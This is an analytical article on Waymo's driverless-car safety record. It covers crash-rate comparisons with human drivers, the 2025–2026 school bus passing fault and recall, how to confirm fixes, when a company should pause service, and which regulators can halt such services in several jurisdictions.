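On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at impact that it would have had with a human driving.

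That comparison begins when the child appears, but other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph. NHTSA is therefore examining how the car is meant to behave around schools at drop-off time. By the UN rules' standard, the car may have been driving competently but not carefully.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, and the company reports these crash rates per million miles:

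| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%, and those that injured cyclists were down 86%.

The benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of these are not reported to police. Without that adjustment the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

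The figures for serious injuries correspond to about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, even with a count as small as three. If the benchmark is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

Waymo made this comparison itself. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo lists which reports it used, so outsiders can check the counts. The mileage is harder to check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such studies need mileage from the operator, which limits them to companies that publish it. A strong record for Waymo is therefore not evidence about its competitors.

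Insurance claims are another measure that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so older cars in the human fleet explain little of the difference. Waymo was involved in this research too. Quartz (2026) reports that the company has collaborated with the reinsurer Swiss Re and that its research has been peer reviewed.

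Critics mostly question how widely the results apply. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crashes per mile are a better measure than crash counts, but that the comparison still depends on how researchers construct the benchmark and on where and in what conditions the cars drive. Quartz mentions analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars treat closed freeway lanes. The miles also come from many versions of the software, some of which Waymo replaced long ago.

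These are good reasons not to apply the 95% figure to a new city in winter, but they give little reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than average drivers would have on the same streets.

### What a low crash rate leaves open

A fleet can have a large semantic gap and still have few crashes. Suppose it passes stopped school buses illegally 20 times, and each pass has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. The expected number of collisions is 0.02, too few to notice among the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record. Blocking an ambulance would not add to the crash count.

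Other people may also prevent a crash by braking or waiting, and if they don't, the crash can look like their fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common for Waymo than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% less common and made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. This pattern could arise because Waymo's cars stop where other drivers expect them to go, or because even a car that drives perfectly cannot stop others from hitting it from behind. The published totals do not separate these two causes.

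If the specification omitted something both common and dangerous, such as yielding to pedestrians at crossings, the injuries would probably show up within a few million miles. A low crash rate is therefore moderately good evidence that the specification covers frequent dangers, but very weak evidence about how the vehicle handles rare situations or whether it annoys or delays people.

### The school bus recall

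On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down its other side. A media report led NHTSA to open its first inquiry on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and similar incidents had probably happened before.

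Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. The company had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, Waymo explains that a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and then drive on to clear the road.

Each of these rules is sensible, but the cars gave priority to the wrong one. This fault had probably existed for some time, because the feature for making way was older than the software release of 20 August, when the behaviour first appeared. That release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then sometimes classified a car as blocking a bus when the car should have stayed put. The form does not establish whether Waymo's specification lacked a ranking of the rules for this case or the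 software failed to follow one.

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it wrote to the Austin Independent School District to say that software updates were in place.

Austin ISD replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and five came after Waymo's letter. In one, the robotaxi passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

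Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. The five passes are therefore weak evidence that the fix had failed, but they suggest Waymo reassured the district too early.

Waymo refused to pause, and a district spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment" (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had paused or planned to, and whether it would file a recall for the fix.

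On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall that covered 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited Waymo's record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record concerns injuries, but the complaint was that the cars were illegally passing school buses. Every recalled car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the fault and the remedy on the federal record.

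### After the fix

The violations continued on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane while a child was getting ready to cross to a bus. By late January, according to Blad, Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine. They included the pass on 12 January that followed a remote agent's wrong answer. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that investigators later added an incident from 25 March.

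In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall has worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the fix was supposedly complete. Austin's public counts show 19 incidents before that point and a handful after it, so NHTSA must be using other reports or counting differently. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received "no citations since March 2026".

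The fix may have corrected the fault it was meant for. Waymo linked only 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, to the mistaken attempt to make way. Atlanta was counting violations from May 2025, months before the August release, and the wrong answer in January was another, separate failure. It seems likely that several faults led to the same offence and that Waymo had repaired one of them, but NHTSA has not yet established the causes.

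Waymo has also said that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that the cars may have been ten times worse. Neither claim is easy to check. School transport officials estimate from surveys that American drivers pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year. Americans drive around 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one offence every 70,000 miles. Waymo's 1.5 offences a week in Austin would be a lower rate if its cars drove more than about 105,000 miles a week there, which is plausible given that they had driven 21 million miles in the city by June 2026.

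This calculation favours Waymo, but miles are a poor measure because many are driven on freeways or at night, with no school buses around. The useful figure is violations per stopped school bus encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered one.

### A procedure for correcting the vehicle

The school bus case suggests six steps for dealing with a fault in service.

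| Step | What it involves | What happened with the school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watch for behaviour that breaks the law or surprises people | Waymo's monitoring found one case, and bus cameras and a media report revealed others |
| Find the link that failed | Check the expectation, the intention, the requirement, the software and any remote advice | Engineers found a wrong priority, and a remote agent made a separate error |
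| Restrict operation | Keep the car out of the situation until the fix works | Waymo declined to pause |
| Change the requirement | State what the car must do, and which rule comes first | Staying stopped now outranks making way |
| Test for side effects | Repeat tests of behaviour that nobody meant to change | The August update had caused the fault |
| Confirm on the road | Count encounters and failures after the fix | Violations continued, and a federal inquiry is open |

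Detection often depends on people outside the company. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while Atlanta relies more on someone happening to see the offence. Koopman wonders whether other companies would learn of such behaviour before it appeared on social media. Burton and McDermid also recommend tracking early signs, such as more frequent interventions by remote staff, and checking whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. A developer who assumed that cars rarely block buses could have tracked how often the software reported blocking one, and might have noticed the jump in September.

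A count of violations doesn't show what went wrong in each one, so engineers have to trace each incident separately. Changing which of two rules takes priority, for example, won't stop a remote agent from misreading an image. If the company announces after such a change that the problem is fixed, the next violation looks like a broken promise even when it has a different cause.

If the new requirement forbids a car to move at all while a school bus is signalling, the car may block a fire engine that comes up behind it. The developer has to decide whether the car may creep aside without passing the bus, and test that too. The August release shows the risk of testing only the part that changed, because engineers who altered a prediction method had no obvious reason to retest the rule about school buses.

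Confirming that the fix works takes longer than installing it. Peña told a local station that Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they encounter 3,000 and fail 1.5 times a week, or once in 2,000 encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen to a tenth of that, one in 20,000, would require 60,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 20 weeks.

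Waymo's statement about citations covers roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holiday. If no violations occurred in those weeks, that would be just enough to show a tenfold improvement on Austin's rate from autumn 2025. But a citation requires someone to record the offence and the police to act on it, so there could have been violations that led to no citation. Waymo has also presumably updated its software since March, and strictly the count should restart after an update. The statement is encouraging, but NHTSA would need records of the encounters themselves to determine whether violations have fallen that far.

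### When a company should stand down

Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once evidence proves that its cars repeatedly break a traffic law, and whether people outside the company should take part in the decision. He argues that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, yet Waymo faced no apparent consequence from state regulators.

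A fleet drives far more than any one person, so comparing their totals directly is unfair to Waymo. The district's complaint about repetition is harder to dismiss, because thousands of cars with the same software will repeat the same mistake until someone fixes the software. The district's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, and that "the Waymos were not learning". Koopman puts the repeat-offence rate among Austin's human drivers at 2%.

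But there is a serious argument for Waymo's refusal to pause: if its cars stop running, some passengers will travel with human drivers, who crash more. Suppose the cars drive 50,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours in question. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 0.17 serious injury crashes per million miles, and its own cars have had none. If human drivers took over all those miles, they would cause about one extra serious crash every 118 weeks. In that time, at 1.5 illegal passes a week, Waymo's cars would illegally pass 176 buses. On these numbers, the pause would prevent more serious injuries than it caused only if more than one in 176 illegal passes seriously injured someone.

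That may well be too high a rate, so the injury test gives some support to continuing. But the calculation compares a full pause with no restriction, and Waymo had other choices. Koopman mentions putting backup drivers in the cars, or avoiding school buses by using the online apps that track them. Either would have protected the children while keeping much of the service running. Continuing without restriction also shifts risk from passengers, who choose to ride, to children, who have no say in it.

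Under a reasonable rule, a company would restrict operation as soon as it confirmed a repeated and dangerous violation, choose the narrowest restriction that keeps the cars out of the situation, and lift it only after the confirmation step. A full halt makes sense when the car cannot recognise the situation well enough to avoid it. Waymo could have published such a rule before the first incident and avoided arguing with a school district over the risk while the violations continued.

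### Who can approve, restrict or halt a service

The power to stop a driverless service varies widely between jurisdictions.

| | Who approves the vehicle or service | Who can restrict or halt it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Manufacturers certify that vehicles meet federal standards, with no prior approval of how they drive | NHTSA, through investigations and recalls |
| United States, states | Varies; California requires permits | State agencies, such as California's DMV |
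| Great Britain | Ministers authorise vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Ministers, who can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| European Union | A national authority grants type approval, valid across the EU | National authorities and the European Commission; each country also controls operation on its roads |
| UN rules | National authorities, in countries that apply the regulation | The same authorities; the UN itself approves and halts nothing |

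In the United States, federal law regulates vehicle safety and the states regulate drivers, an awkward division when a vehicle drives itself. NHTSA can demand information from a company, press it to recall vehicles or order a recall. A company that fails to answer a demand for information risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. The NTSB investigates in more depth but can only make recommendations, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to many of them. He would like federal standards to include driving tests that cover how vehicles respond to school buses, red lights and railway crossings.

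States can act faster. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and, The Straits Times reports, barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026. In Austin, the school district could ask Waymo to stop and could report violations to the police. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* puts the resulting fines at $300 each, which is unlikely to influence a company of Waymo's size.

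Britain plans to separate authorising a vehicle from monitoring it in use. Burton and McDermid report that the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had proposed such a split. A manufacturer would first submit a safety case, and a regulator would then compare the vehicle's performance with a target. If one manufacturer missed the target, the regulator would work with that company. If all of them missed it, the regulator would suspect that the rules were at fault and revise them. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then. A permit for a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which gives a city more influence than Austin's school district had.

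EU approval combines tests in set scenarios with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and simulation tools. Manufacturers must also report on vehicles in service. The new UN regulation uses similar methods, but its six-month objection period lasts until the end of January 2027, so no authority can grant an approval under it in December 2026. The parallel global technical regulation is open to countries that certify vehicles differently, such as the United States, but it has no effect in a country until that country adopts it into law.
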